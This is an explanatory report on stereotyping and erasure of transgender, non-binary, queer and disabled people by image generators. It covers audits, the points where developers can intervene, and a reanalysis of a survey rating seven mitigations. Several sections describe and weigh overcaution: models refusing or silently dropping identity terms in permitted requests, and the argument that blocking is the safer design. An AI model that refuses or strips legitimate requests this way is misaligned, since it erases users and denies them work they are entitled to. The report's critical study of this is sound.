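# How affected users rate fixes for identity-related harms in image generators

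## Identity-related harms in image generators and where they can be reduced

An image generator, or text-to-image model, produces an image from a written description called a prompt. Image generators became widely known in the summer of 2022, when the freely accessible DALL·E mini went viral and its users produced some 50,000 images a day. Many users posted pictures that repeated familiar stereotypes, such as white men in response to a neutral prompt for a CEO or a programmer. In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) then tried prompts that named non-cisgender people, their term for anyone who is not a cisgender man or woman (a cisgender person's gender matches the sex on their birth record). The figures in the resulting images were often cartoonish, wore the colours of flags associated with the identity, and were almost always white.

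Identity-related harm is harm that a system causes by how it depicts, or fails to depict, people of a given identity. To reduce it, developers can have the system ignore identity words in the prompt, refuse the request, warn the user, choose who appears when the prompt doesn't specify an identity, or follow whatever the user specifies. They can also change the training data. Each response acts at a particular stage between the training data and the final image, and that stage limits what it can fix.

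### What happens to a prompt

The standard method is diffusion, which Vonderhaar, Taylor and colleagues (2025) outline in *Exclusive Flux*. During training, the software adds noise to an existing picture in steps until only noise remains, and the model learns what each step did. To make a new picture, the model reverses the process, starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, with the prompt guiding each step, until an image is left.

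Image generators learn how to respond to words from training data made up of pictures paired with text, usually from the web. Both the pictures and the text can introduce bias. If most photographs of nurses show women, the generator will be more likely to show a woman when asked for a nurse. People also caption a photograph "beautiful woman" more often when the woman is white. Ungless and colleagues point out that captions almost never mention that someone is cisgender, so "a woman" in the training data nearly always means a cisgender woman. The word "transgender" appears when someone thought it worth mentioning, and a good deal of the material labelled with it is pornography.

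A diffusion model also produces a complete picture when the prompt contains a term that its training data barely covers. It removes noise at every step as usual, and the result may have little to do with the term.

Two kinds of prompt need separate treatment from here on. Some prompts name an identity, such as "a transgender woman at a corporate event". Others, such as "a CEO", leave identity open, so the system has to fill in a gender, an age and a skin colour. Whatever it shows for an attribute that the prompt leaves open is its default. When a prompt names an identity, a single picture can be plainly wrong. One picture of a male CEO is not an error, because the problem with open prompts only shows up over many images. For example, *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) counts 84.5% men across five occupations in the output of open-source models. Many prompts are mixed, including the first example,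 which specifies gender but leaves race to the default.

### Misrepresentation and erasure

Discussions of these harms usually start with the distinction between allocational and representational harms, which Barocas and colleagues drew in 2017. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) restates it. An allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly deprives members of a group of opportunities or resources, typically in employment, finance or housing, as when a hiring tool passes over qualified applicants from one group. A representational harm occurs when a system influences what people believe about a group in a way that damages the group's standing in society. The paper's example is an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women.

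Image generators mostly cause representational harms, though the boundary with other kinds of harm is not always clear. Ungless and colleagues count the ability to use a service as a resource. On that reading, a transgender shop owner who cannot get a usable advertising picture of people like herself has also suffered an allocational harm. Others would class her case separately as a quality-of-service harm, which *Back to the Communities* (2025) describes as a system working well for one group and poorly for others.

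Misrepresentation, one of the two forms of representational harm that matter most in what follows, is the false depiction of a group, for example by stereotype, sexualisation or caricature. When Ungless and colleagues asked DALL·E mini for a "Two-spirit man at a corporate event" (two-spirit is a term that some Indigenous North Americans use for their gender), the output showed a pair of barely human figures, as if "two" meant the number of people. An image can also match the prompt and still misrepresent a group. In *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), the generators depict the requested gender every time, but they show the man doing the job and the woman posing for the camera.

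Erasure is leaving a group out of the images, including when the user asked for that group. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, generated over three million images with five models and sorted the people in them only into men and women, partly because the models produced no distinct features that would mark anyone as non-binary. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) calls the absence of a group "omission" and reserves "erasure" for cases where a group appears but with the symbols of another, usually dominant, group in place of its own. Here "erasure" covers both. In *Going PLACES* (2026), local testers in the Global South most often found the second kind, with models failing to render culturally significant objects correctly and replacing regional ones with their nearest Western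 equivalents.

Reducing one of these two harms can increase the other. A system can avoid caricaturing transgender people by never drawing them, but this leaves them out. If it always draws them on request, current models will sometimes caricature them badly. Most of the disagreement over fixes is about which outcome is worse and who should decide.

### The 2023 audit

The paper by Ungless and colleagues combines a survey of 35 non-cisgender people with an audit of the images produced by three models: DALL·E mini, OpenAI's DALL·E 2, and version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download. All three are long superseded, but the audit still matters because it established what the survey's respondents were reacting to.

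The researchers combined ten words for trans status, including "transgender", "nonbinary", "queer", "latinx", "two-spirit" and "cisgender", with nouns and pronouns in ten sentence templates. Five templates were minimal ("A … person"), and five came from real commercial web captions, such as "… person at a corporate event". For comparison, they included versions with no status word, since "a man" in practice yields a cisgender man. This made 231 prompts. Each model generated four images per prompt, and six annotators labelled 984 of the images for photorealism, nudity, flags, and text or symbols.

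Actual or implied nudity appeared in 14% of the images for two-spirit terms and 12% of those for trans terms, both significantly more than for prompts that did not specify trans status. In the starkest example, adding the word "transgender" to a Stable Diffusion prompt about men enjoying a public park in summer produced an image with much less clothing.

Text or symbols appeared in 28% of the images for non-binary terms, again significantly above the unmarked comparison. Flags were most common for queer terms (18%), then latinx (15%) and trans (12%). Annotators also scored photorealism on a four-point scale, where latinx terms averaged 2.8, ordinary words such as "man" and "woman" 2.7, and two-spirit terms 2.2. The researchers chose these features from work on dehumanisation, since showing people as cartoons or replacing them with flags suggests that they are not quite real.

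The annotators agreed well overall (0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement), but only at 0.56 on whether they saw a flag, so the flag figures are the least reliable. The percentages also pool three quite different models, and the 984 images are split among seven identity groups, which leaves few for each. Prompts with the explicit word "cisgender" produced nudity 8% of the time, and the researchers suspect that the fragment "gender" was the trigger. Some of the effect may therefore come from the wording of the prompt rather than the group it names. That distinction matters to a developer looking for the cause, though it does little for people who need those words to describe themselves.

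The researchers also saw patterns by eye that the annotators' labels had missed. Pictures of transgender women often had features that viewers read as masculine, such as facial hair and a muscular frame. Some transgender women do look like this, so no single image is wrong, but a model that draws only such women is stereotyping.

### What newer models do with a named identity

Image quality has improved greatly since 2022. Audits from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the crudest of these failures have become less common, but that image generators still depict identity groups in a narrow range of ways.

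The largest of them concerns disability. *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026) introduces INCLUDE-BENCH, a set of 352 prompts that describe a person as disabled, impaired, blind, deaf, deafblind, mute or mobility impaired, or give no such label. Eight prompts add no further detail (for example, "Photo of a disabled Person"). The others add a gender, age or race, a place such as a museum, or an activity such as reading a book. Seventeen models produced 20 images for each prompt, 119,680 in all. Fifteen of the models are open, and two are closed commercial products: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini. These two are recent but no longer current. OpenAI has since moved to Images 2.0 and then 2.5, and its *Deployment safety* page now lists a 2.6.

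One program cropped out the main person in each picture, another captioned the crop, and a clustering algorithm sorted the crops into ten groups by appearance. In two of the groups, "wheelchair" was the leading word in the captions. Because every label had the same number of prompts, the published shares imply that these two groups contained about four-fifths of all "mobility impaired" pictures and nearly three-quarters of the "disabled" ones. The pattern held across all the models. The models also tended to represent "blind" with a blindfold, which blind people do not generally wear.

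Naming a disability also changed who appeared in the images. The researchers divided how often a type of person appeared with a label by how often the same type appeared without one. For older white women, the ratio was 11.4 under "disabled" and 19.6 under "mobility impaired". For young white women, it was 0.31 under "disabled". The large ratios partly reflect how rarely older women appear by default, but the direction is consistent, and asking for a disabled person mostly produces images of older white people.

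Lichtenberg and colleagues explain this with a theory of stereotypes from economics, which holds that people remember a group by the features that best distinguish it from others, even when few members have them. A generator that over-weights the most distinctive visual cue would depict groups in the same way. Two of their measurements fit this idea. One scores how closely an image matches the prompt, and the other, the Vendi score, estimates how many visually distinct kinds of picture a set contains. The wheelchair clusters scored highest on match (0.24 and 0.22) and lowest on variety (1.96 each), while a cluster of people running or at the gym scored 0.18 on match and 2.43 on variety. On these figures, a developer who tuned a model for a higher match score would be tuning it toward the wheelchair. Adding an activity to the prompt made the disabled figures look more competent by the benchmark's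 measure, but the researchers judge the overall gain from context to be limited.

The main weakness is that no disabled person looked at the images. The scoring models were trained on much the same web data as the generators and may share their associations. Many disabled people do use wheelchairs, and automated counts cannot show which depictions a disabled viewer would object to.

For sexual orientation and gender, the best recent evidence is the audit by Vonderhaar and colleagues of Flux, a family of models from Black Forest Labs. Their base prompt was "a photo taken with a Nikon Z9 of a romantic couple". They changed one phrase at a time, generated 160 images for each version, and sorted the couples by the gender each person conventionally presented as. The table gives the percentage of images in each category for the base prompt and six of the identity terms.

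| Term added to the prompt | Two men | Two women | At least one non-binary-presenting person | A man and a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 96.9 |
| gay | 79.4 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 17.5 |
| lesbian | 0.0 | 74.4 | 1.3 | 24.4 |
| queer | 35.6 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 57.5 |
| LGBTQ+ | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 80.6 |
| same-sex | 8.8 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 82.5 |
| non-binary | 6.3 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 85.6 |

Prompts using "gay" or "lesbian" mostly produced usable pictures, but those using broader or more formal terms mostly did not. "Same-sex" was the worst of these terms in practice, producing largely pornographic pictures of a man and a woman. These failures erase identities that users explicitly request, and they affect users unevenly. A user who types "lesbian" gets a usable picture about three times in four, while one who types "non-binary" almost never does. When a non-binary figure did appear, it was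 a masculine-looking person in feminine clothing 97.7% of the time.

Sexualisation also persisted. Across both experiments, 54.4% of the men in gay couples were partly or fully undressed, compared with 14.7% of the men in heterosexual couples. The researchers used Fluxmania V, a version that a user had posted on the sharing site CivitAI, and some of these results may come from that user's modifications. Sorting couples by appearance also has limits, since a man and a woman in a photograph may both be bisexual or transgender.

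Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found similar results for other models in a study of beauty standards, *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 and F-Lite to generate images of men, women and non-binary people with various physical traits, then had 60 people rate 1,200 of the images. Raters judged non-binary figures with unflattering traits, such as large ears, to look younger than women with any traits and more sexualised than women with neutral traits. The paper's demographic table lists all 60 raters as women, so this study also lacked ratings from non-binary people.

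### Where a developer can step in

Suppose a user types "a transgender woman at a corporate event" into a current commercial image generator. OpenAI's products are a convenient example because the company documents their stages.

The first chance to reduce these harms comes months before an image is generated, when the developer chooses the training pictures and their captions. Developers already filter training data for safety. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) mentions classifiers that reduce explicit content. Filtering has had mixed results. F-Lite was trained only on images marked safe for work, yet Dinkar and colleagues found no significant difference between its ratings and those of Stable Diffusion 3.5. Raters placed 22% of the two models' images on the explicit half of the scale. Developers can also add training data, such as more and better pictures of transgender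 women at work.

*Prompt handling* begins when the user submits a request. In OpenAI's system, a language model first checks the request against policy and can refuse it. A request that passes may still be changed before an image is generated. According to OpenAI's documentation for programmers, the chat model automatically revises the prompt. In the documentation's example, the prompt describes a cat hugging an otter, and the revision adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the style should be heartwarming. The same mechanism can insert an identity where the prompt left one open, or suppress one by dropping the word "transgender" and passing on only "a woman at a corporate event".

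During *generation*, a developer can alter the model or steer it while it removes the noise. Vonderhaar and colleagues survey the techniques. Some find a biased feature in the model's internal representation and substitute a different direction. Others edit the weights in the layers that connect words to parts of the image. Most of this work targets how often each group appears, which does not determine how the group is depicted. In Chakraborty and colleagues' published examples, the Fair Diffusion method still left every woman posing or idle, and they had to build a separate correction for this.

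An *output filter* then checks the finished picture. OpenAI uses a second model to check it and withholds anything that violates policy; Stable Diffusion 1.5 replaced flagged pictures with a black square. A filter can stop a pornographic picture of a transgender woman from reaching the user, but it cannot supply the ordinary one the user wanted. We can also learn little about identity-related harm at this stage from developers' published tests. OpenAI reports that 1.09% of deliberately provocative prompts got a violating image past the safeguards of its main 2.5 model. The results cover nine policy categories, including sexual content, hate and violence, but none is named for stereotyping or leaving a group out.

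The last place to reduce harms is the *interface*, meaning everything around the picture. A developer can attach a warning, offer a control for setting the identity of the people shown, or let the user ask for corrections, as OpenAI's tools do over several turns of conversation. Corrections only help if the model can draw what the user asks for. Someone who wanted a non-binary couple from the version of Flux in the audit could have rephrased the request many times and still received mostly pictures of a man and a woman.

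## How non-cisgender respondents rated seven proposed fixes

*Queer NLP* (2026), a review of research on queer people and language technology, found that this research has pointed out bias more often than it has reduced it, and that it could do much more to involve the people affected. In an early attempt to involve them, Ungless and colleagues asked 35 non-cisgender people to rate seven ways of reducing the harm. The survey was published in July 2023 together with the team's image audit. Four of the respondents later gave interviews.

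### Recruitment and the order of questions

The researchers recruited respondents through social media posts and the community group of Queer in AI, an organisation of queer AI researchers. Respondents had to identify as non-cisgender and have some familiarity with AI. The researchers left the words "trans" and "transgender" out of the posts to reach people who don't describe themselves that way, though 30 of the 35 respondents said they were trans. Respondents were not paid.

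The researchers wanted respondents who knew something about AI so that they could keep the technical explanation short and avoid leading questions. On average, respondents rated their own familiarity with AI at 3.8 out of 5. Ten were students, and the next most common occupation was software engineer. The group also included a photographer and a therapist. Twenty-eight had tried an image generator, including any who first tried one while filling in the survey.

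After giving consent, respondents answered optional questions about themselves. They then read a short explanation of how image generators work and how developers train them, with an example of output from Craiyon, the public website that grew out of DALL·E mini. Next, the researchers explained that they were studying the potential for harm, quoted a list of commercial uses from OpenAI's documentation for DALL·E 2, and asked whether any of these could turn out badly for non-cisgender people. Thirty-three of the 35 said yes. Thirty-three were worried about marketing and 32 about education, but only 13 saw a risk in architecture, real estate and design. The average severity rating was 3.3 on a scale from 1 ("No impact on lives") to 5 ("Significantly hinders lives"). Respondents then described a harmful scenario in their own words before seeing the seven proposals.

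The researchers acknowledge that this order could have primed people to expect harm, though two respondents still rejected the premise. Any priming should have lowered ratings most for the proposal to leave the models unchanged, because respondents had just described what those models might do.

### The ratings

Respondents rated their satisfaction with each proposal on a scale from 1, labeled "Extremely dissatisfied (I would not like to see this solution implemented)", to 7, labeled as the opposite, with 4 meaning neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. The researchers drew the proposals from what existing models already did and from casual conversations with colleagues and community members about the images in the audit.

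The table illustrates what each proposal would do with the prompt "a transgender woman at a corporate event". Respondents read general descriptions, not this example.

| Proposal | What the system would do | Mean rating | Most common rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training images | Use the whole prompt, after training on additional pictures of non-cisgender people | 5.3 | 7 |
| No change | Use the whole prompt, as before | 3.5 | 3 |
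| Offensiveness warning | Use the whole prompt and warn that the picture might be offensive | 3.0 | 2 |
| Symbol | Ignore "transgender" but add a flag, pin or other symbol | 2.8 | 1 |
| Notice | Ignore "transgender" and tell the user so, giving the avoidance of harmful misrepresentation as the reason | 2.7 | 1 |
| Drop all gender terms | Ignore both "transgender" and "woman" | 2.5 | 1 |
| Drop non-cisgender terms | Ignore "transgender" and draw a woman at a corporate event | 2.0 | 1 |

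Adding more training images was the only option that scored above the midpoint on average. Most respondents were dissatisfied with leaving the models of the time unchanged, but that option still came second, ahead of all five quick fixes. Based on these averages, adding any of the quick fixes would have made respondents dislike the models more.

The ranking also follows how each proposal treats the identity term. The three that use the whole prompt rank highest, and the four that suppress the term by dropping it rank lowest. In their written scenarios, respondents described fears of deliberate abuse far more often than of accidental harm, with examples including propaganda and software for recognising trans people. They still rated suppression lowest, which is striking because it would at least hinder someone trying to make transphobic pictures by naming the group.

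Some proposals differ by a single feature, so comparing their mean ratings gives a rough estimate of that feature's effect. Silently dropping non-cisgender terms scored 2.0. Telling the user raised the mean by 0.7, adding a symbol raised it by 0.8, and extending the rule to everyone's gender terms raised it by 0.5. Adding a warning to an otherwise unchanged picture lowered the mean by 0.5. Respondents may prefer a system to be open about its own behaviour but dislike a label that casts doubt on the picture, and by extension on the people in it. Differences this small could also be due to chance.

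Opinion varied more than the averages suggest. Ratings of the offensiveness warning had two peaks, one of them at mildly satisfied, and a few respondents were satisfied with the symbol. Ungless and colleagues write in their discussion that respondents "almost universally rejected" the quick fixes. That is too strong for the warning and the symbol, given their own results, but it fits the plan to drop only non-cisgender terms, which nobody was clearly satisfied with. That plan's mean of 2.0 implies that at least 23 of the 35 respondents rated it below 4. More training images had the highest mean, 5.3, which implies that at least 20 people rated it 4 or higher, but as many as 15 could have been dissatisfied with it.

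### What 35 ratings can support

Small surveys produce gaps by chance, especially when individual answers vary widely. Ungless and colleagues don't report the standard deviation, the usual measure of that variation, but on a scale with fixed ends the mean limits how large it can be.

For a given mean, answers on a 1-to-7 scale vary most when everyone picks either 1 or 7. If a share p of respondents picks 7 and the rest pick 1, the mean m is 1 + 6p and the variance is 36p(1 − p), which equals (7 − m)(m − 1). The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is at most √((7 − m)(m − 1)).

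The mean rating for no change is 3.5, so the standard deviation can be at most 2.96. Dividing that by the square root of 35 gives a standard error of 0.50, which is roughly how far the mean of a random sample this size tends to fall from the population mean. The conventional 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or 0.98. The mean for no change is only 0.5 below the neutral rating of 4, so with the largest possible spread it could not be distinguished from neutral. The other six means can be, because their margins are at most 0.94 and each is at least one point from 4.

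Comparing two proposals requires a wider margin because both means are uncertain. The next table assumes the largest possible spread for each proposal and that a person's ratings of the two are independent.

| Comparison | Gap in means | Largest 95% margin | Gap exceeds margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training images over no change | 1.8 | 1.3 | Yes |
| More training images over offensiveness warning | 2.3 | 1.3 | Yes |
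| No change over drop non-cisgender terms | 1.5 | 1.2 | Yes |
| No change over drop all gender terms | 1.0 | 1.3 | No |
| No change over notice | 0.8 | 1.3 | No |
| No change over symbol | 0.7 | 1.3 | No |
| No change over offensiveness warning | 0.5 | 1.4 | No |
| Symbol over drop non-cisgender terms | 0.8 | 1.2 | No |

The lead of more training images over each of the four kinds of suppression also exceeds its margin. The margins would be wider if people who liked one proposal consistently disliked the other. In the worst case, the lead over no change (1.8) would fall just short of its margin (1.9), but the leads over the five quick fixes would still exceed theirs.

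These are upper limits, and real answers are seldom so extreme. If the standard deviation were 1.7 for every proposal, which is a guess at a more typical value, the margin for a comparison would shrink to about 0.8. The "no change" option would then also be clearly ahead of dropping all gender terms, and its lead over the notice would be about equal to the margin. The half-point difference between "no change" and the offensiveness warning could still easily be due to chance.

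These 35 respondents rated doing nothing above every quick fix. That ranking may not hold for a wider group, though doing nothing would probably still rate above silently dropping non-cisgender terms. There is no sign that any quick fix would rate above doing nothing. The apparent benefits of adding a notice or a symbol would need to be tested in a larger study.

The 35 respondents were volunteers who answered a call about harm. All of these margins also assume random sampling, so they cannot correct for who chose to reply.

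### Mitigations that nobody rated

The seven proposals did not include refusal, which is a sizeable gap because DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion both refused some of the audit's prompts. Ungless and colleagues think respondents would have rejected refusal too, given how often they spoke about the harm of not being represented. That seems likely, but respondents could rate refusal differently from suppression, because a person who gets no picture knows at once that the system has failed them, while suppression removes their identity term without telling them and produces a picture of somebody else.

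The survey also didn't cover what a system should show by default, since all the proposals dealt with prompts that name a gender identity. Respondents didn't rate whether "a CEO" should sometimes produce a transgender CEO, or whether a system should rewrite open prompts behind the scenes to vary who appears. The closest proposal was to drop all gender terms, which would turn a specific prompt into an open one. Some respondents worried that the model would then show only a single gender.

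Respondents raised user customisation themselves. After the seven ratings, the survey asked for other solutions, and 22 people responded. One researcher sorted the answers into recurring ideas and a second checked the sorting. The main themes were representative training data, unhappiness with the seven proposals, changes in society, community involvement, and the ability to alter a picture after the system has made it. Because nobody rated customisation, we can't rank it against more training images, which scored 5.3. An open question also tends to undercount support, because it only records people who thought of the idea unprompted.

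The researchers also ran the interviews to get beyond their own list. They invited six interested respondents who differed in identity, occupation, country and opinion of the proposals, and four accepted: a white non-binary person aged 43, a non-binary person aged 33 with Black, Indigenous South American, Middle Eastern and white ancestry, a white Bulgarian genderqueer person aged 30, and a Hispanic agender person aged 38. The interviews had no fixed script beyond some opening questions about identity. Eddie Ungless, the paper's first author and a member of the community, asked the interviewees what harms they expected and how they would like generators to treat identity terms.

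The interviewees also disliked the quick fixes, for much the same reasons as in the survey. All four had already taken that survey, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. The interviews are more useful for views the rating scale couldn't capture. Several interviewees felt they could not use the existing generators because the models would not represent them as readily as cisgender people. One wanted the community to give feedback on the output so that developers would learn what people felt was right for them. Another thought nobody should use the technology. A scale of satisfaction with a fix has no obvious place for that last view, and a 1 from this person would mean something different from a 1 from someone who wanted a better generator.

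### Who the respondents were

Thirty of the 35 respondents were white. Three identified as Black, Latinx or Indigenous, and three as people of colour; these two groups only partly overlapped. All but one respondent lived in North America, Europe or Australia, and 27 spoke English as a first language. Respondents were aged 19 to 57, with a mean age of 30.

The sample also poorly represents the groups that the image generators treated worst. Two-spirit people, for example, fared especially badly in the audit, but no respondent chose the survey's "two-spirit" gender option. Twenty-five respondents described themselves as non-binary, some alongside other terms.

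It is hard to say how many respondents were transgender women, because a transcription error changed the intended options "man" and "woman" to "male" and "female", which some people read as referring to sex at birth. Eight respondents ticked "female" and one wrote in "woman". None of the four interviewees was a transgender woman, which the researchers name as an important gap. The gap matters for the ratings because the generators in the audit often sexualised trans people. The survey can't show whether someone who expects a pornographic picture of herself would be more willing to accept a warning or a filter, or angrier about being offered one, than someone who expects a cartoon with a flag.

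Respondents' familiarity with AI could have skewed the ratings. Ungless and colleagues worry that people who know AI propose what seems technically feasible and leave out what they would really like. Many respondents named training data as the source of the harm when they described their scenarios, as people who work with AI tend to do. If they had learned to think of bias as a data problem, more data would look like the natural remedy. The general public, who will make up most of the people these systems depict, might have rated that fix lower or had no view on training data.

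### Rating a description and using a fix

Respondents judged each fix from a one-sentence description, so the wording matters. Only the proposal for more training images was described as improving the results, with the developer training the model on additional images "so it better learns to generate images of non-cisgender people". The other descriptions covered what the system would do and, at most, what it was meant to avoid. Some of the winning margin may therefore reflect approval of better pictures, which almost anyone would want, rather than of the method for getting them. The written comments support this reading, because respondents who were asked about possible harms raised doubts about collecting the images.

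The order of the proposals may also have affected the ratings. The paper presents them in a single sequence and doesn't mention shuffling. If respondents saw them in that sequence, they rated the option of no change before they knew the alternatives. The proposal for more training images came fifth, after two kinds of suppression and a warning, which may have made a constructive idea more welcome.

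Descriptions can also make a fix more visible than it would be in use. Everyone who rated the plan to drop non-cisgender terms knew that the system would ignore a word. A user who typed "a transgender woman at a corporate event" and received an ordinary picture of a woman might not notice, and might even be pleased, since many transgender women look just like that. Her opinion could change after a dozen such pictures, or when a friend typed "a non-binary person" and got an obvious man. Ratings of a description reflect people's real objection to the principle, but they don't measure how readily a person gets the image they want. To measure that, researchers would have to let people generate pictures with each fix in place and record what they asked for and what they got.

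"No change" is a partial exception because respondents who had tried an image generator could rate it from experience, though only with the models of 2022. Newer models draw far more convincing people, so the 3.5 rating may not hold in a new survey. The objection to suppression depends less on image quality. If anything, it should grow as models improve, because users whose identity terms are ignored would miss out on better pictures.

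In an interview for Queer in AI's *Don’t ask DALL-E to Draw Trans People* (2023), first author Ungless recalled describing the proposals in very neutral language and said, "I wasn't expecting for people to feel so strongly about it." Ungless paraphrased the replies as "why on earth would you think this is a good idea?" The neutral wording and Ungless's surprise make it less likely that the researchers steered people towards rejection, although Ungless also told the interviewer that none of the solutions was good anyway. Ungless linked the anger to a familiar experience, in which outsiders devise solutions for queer people without discussing them with the community. If that is right, some of the low scores were partly a response to how the fixes were devised. The same fix might score higher if the community had designed it, but the survey could not separate objections to a fix from objections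 to how it was devised.

Satisfaction with a fix does not show that it reduces harm. Ungless (2025), in *Oh, the humanity!*, a doctoral thesis that includes the survey as one of four case studies, argues that simple fixes for bias often do more harm than good, and that a lower bias score is poor evidence that anyone is better off. For image generators, the evidence for the first claim is largely what people predicted when they read about the fixes. Those predictions deserve weight because the people making them know what it is like to be left out or caricatured. But much of the harm they feared would happen through other people, such as a viewer who thinks worse of trans people after seeing a stereotyped picture. The survey did not measure what such viewers believed before or after seeing a picture, so it can't show whether a fix that satisfies the people depicted would also change viewers'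 beliefs.

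## The case for suppressing identity terms or refusing requests

Developers can stop an image generator from caricaturing a group by keeping it from drawing that group. They can suppress the identity term, refuse the request, or withhold the finished picture. None of these needs new training data, so developers can add them to a model already in use. Respondents to the 2023 survey rated suppression lowest, but the argument for it is better than those ratings suggest.

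### The developers' argument

OpenAI explains in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator then new to ChatGPT, that blocking a prompt "helps prevent the generation of disallowed content before it even occurs". If a picture is never made, it can't offend anyone, and nobody can crop it, repost it or use it to mock the people it would have shown.

Early blocking also stops some pictures that later checks miss. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test of 3,112 prompts that the company wrote to provoke forbidden images. In the standard mode, 685 of the resulting images broke the rules. A check on the finished image caught 598 of them, and a check on the prompt caught 60 of the remaining 87, so 27 would have reached users.

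Blocking also takes little work. Joanne Jang, who led model behaviour at OpenAI, acknowledged in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that broad restrictions "always feel safest (and easiest!)", though Jang was arguing for fewer of them. A developer can write a list of blocked words in an afternoon, while collecting good photographs of a small community takes far longer and may never succeed. Ungless and colleagues expect some communities to stay underrepresented in training data because they are small or because gathering their pictures would be unsafe.

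A block can be temporary. OpenAI's 2025 generator refused to imitate the style of living artists while the company learned how artists were using it. The earlier DALL·E models had tried to block every picture of a public figure, but the 2025 generator allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out.

The 2023 audit found that DALL·E mini drew two-spirit people as barely human. The argument for suppression is that a developer who knows this and cannot fix it before the next release must either publish thousands of such pictures or block the term. Blocking it for six months looks like the cautious choice, and it also hinders anyone who wants to produce the caricatures on purpose.

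### What OpenAI and Google allow

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's published rules for image generation do not forbid users to name an identity. OpenAI expects its generator to follow any attributes the user specifies, "even if that means being historically inaccurate". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and its *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) card list the same six kinds of content that Google's policies aim to prevent: child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. Hate speech includes dehumanising members of protected groups, which could cover the worst caricatures, but an ordinary request for "a transgender woman at a corporate event" falls under none of the six.

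When one of these systems refuses such a request today, a filter meant for something else has most likely blocked it by mistake. Jang says that before the 2025 launch, OpenAI's model used to refuse requests to make a person's eyes "look more Asian" or to make someone heavier. It had no clear guidelines on such requests, and by refusing them it was, in Jang's words, "unintentionally implying these attributes were inherently offensive".

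After a false alarm, a user may get a harmless picture or nothing, depending on the kind of content the filter flagged. In OpenAI's tests of its main Images 2.5 model, prompts written to produce hateful images led to a harmless picture 87.7% of the time and a block 11.9% of the time. For sexual prompts, the figures were 10.4% and 89.1%. All of these prompts were deliberate provocations, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary requests. But much of the web material labelled "transgender" is pornography, so a filter that wrongly flagged that word would probably flag it as sexual, and the user would probably get nothing.

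The thinking mode of Images 2.0, which reasons about a request before drawing it, falls somewhere between refusal and suppression. OpenAI trained it to turn a request that would break the rules into a safe one, so the user still gets a picture, though not quite the one described. It produced forbidden images for 6.7% of the provocative prompts, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. This approach is sensible for pornography requests. But if the model wrongly treated the word "transgender" as the risky part of a request, it would draw a picture without it, suppressing the identity term even though no rule required it. OpenAI reports no test for this in either of its 2026 image system cards.

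### One prompt under four designs

Suppose a user types "a transgender man holding his newborn daughter". The table follows the prompt through three kinds of suppression and a refusal.

| Design | What the generator works from | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Drop minority terms only | "a man holding his newborn daughter" | A father and baby, with no sign that the system ignored a word |
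| Drop all gender terms | "a person holding a newborn" | A parent of whichever gender the model favours |
| Drop the term and add a symbol | "a man holding his newborn daughter", plus a flag or pin | The same father, perhaps with a pin in the colours of the transgender flag |
| Refuse | Nothing, if the block comes before generation | An error message or a blank square |

Dropping all gender terms sounds the fairest of these options because the rule applies to everyone. It is also the hardest to carry out, because the system has to remove "man", "his" and "daughter" as well as "transgender" from the prompt, then repair the grammar. Someone who asked for a transgender father might well receive a picture of a mother.

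The outcome would also depend on the product. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 images from four prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image mostly drew women, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 mostly drew men. More than 96% of the people looked white.

The argument that an image never made cannot offend supports refusing requests but not suppressing identity terms, because suppression still produces an image of somebody. The defence of suppression has to be that an accurate image of someone without the requested identity does less harm than an inaccurate image of someone with it.

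### Why respondents objected

Ungless and colleagues asked survey respondents to rate and comment on each proposal. Many wrote that dropping only non-cisgender terms would lead to erasure and othering. The erasure comes from the missing pictures, and the othering from a rule that treats "man" as an ordinary word and "transgender" as a problem. One interviewee described the erasure as effectively deliberate, saying that "not being represented is a way to quash us".

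Extending the rule to all gender terms reduces some of the othering but none of the erasure, which respondents raised again. Several also mentioned lost function, since a generator that ignores part of the prompt is less useful. This version would affect everyone who types "a woman", so a commercial product probably wouldn't keep it for long. The version that singles out a minority is easier to keep because most customers would never notice it.

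One respondent doubted that developers could "keep up" with queer slang or handle ambiguous words. "Queer" can name an identity, serve as an umbrella term for many identities, or mean "strange", so a filter that removes it everywhere would damage prompts unrelated to gender. If the filter missed "enby", a short form of "non-binary", it would treat two people with the same identity differently because one of them used the newer word. The problem is worse outside gender, since "black" and "blind" are everyday words in prompts about cars and windows. A language model that reads the whole sentence could resolve many of these cases, but building and testing it would take more work than a simple word filter.

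Respondents were more divided over the symbol. Most disliked it, and some called it a "cop out" or worried that labelling queer people would stigmatise them. A few saw potential in it because the system would no longer have to show identity through a person's looks. They have a point, since transgender people don't share a single look, and a model that tries to make the identity visible tends to produce someone with a beard and long hair. With a pin, the person shown could have any face or body.

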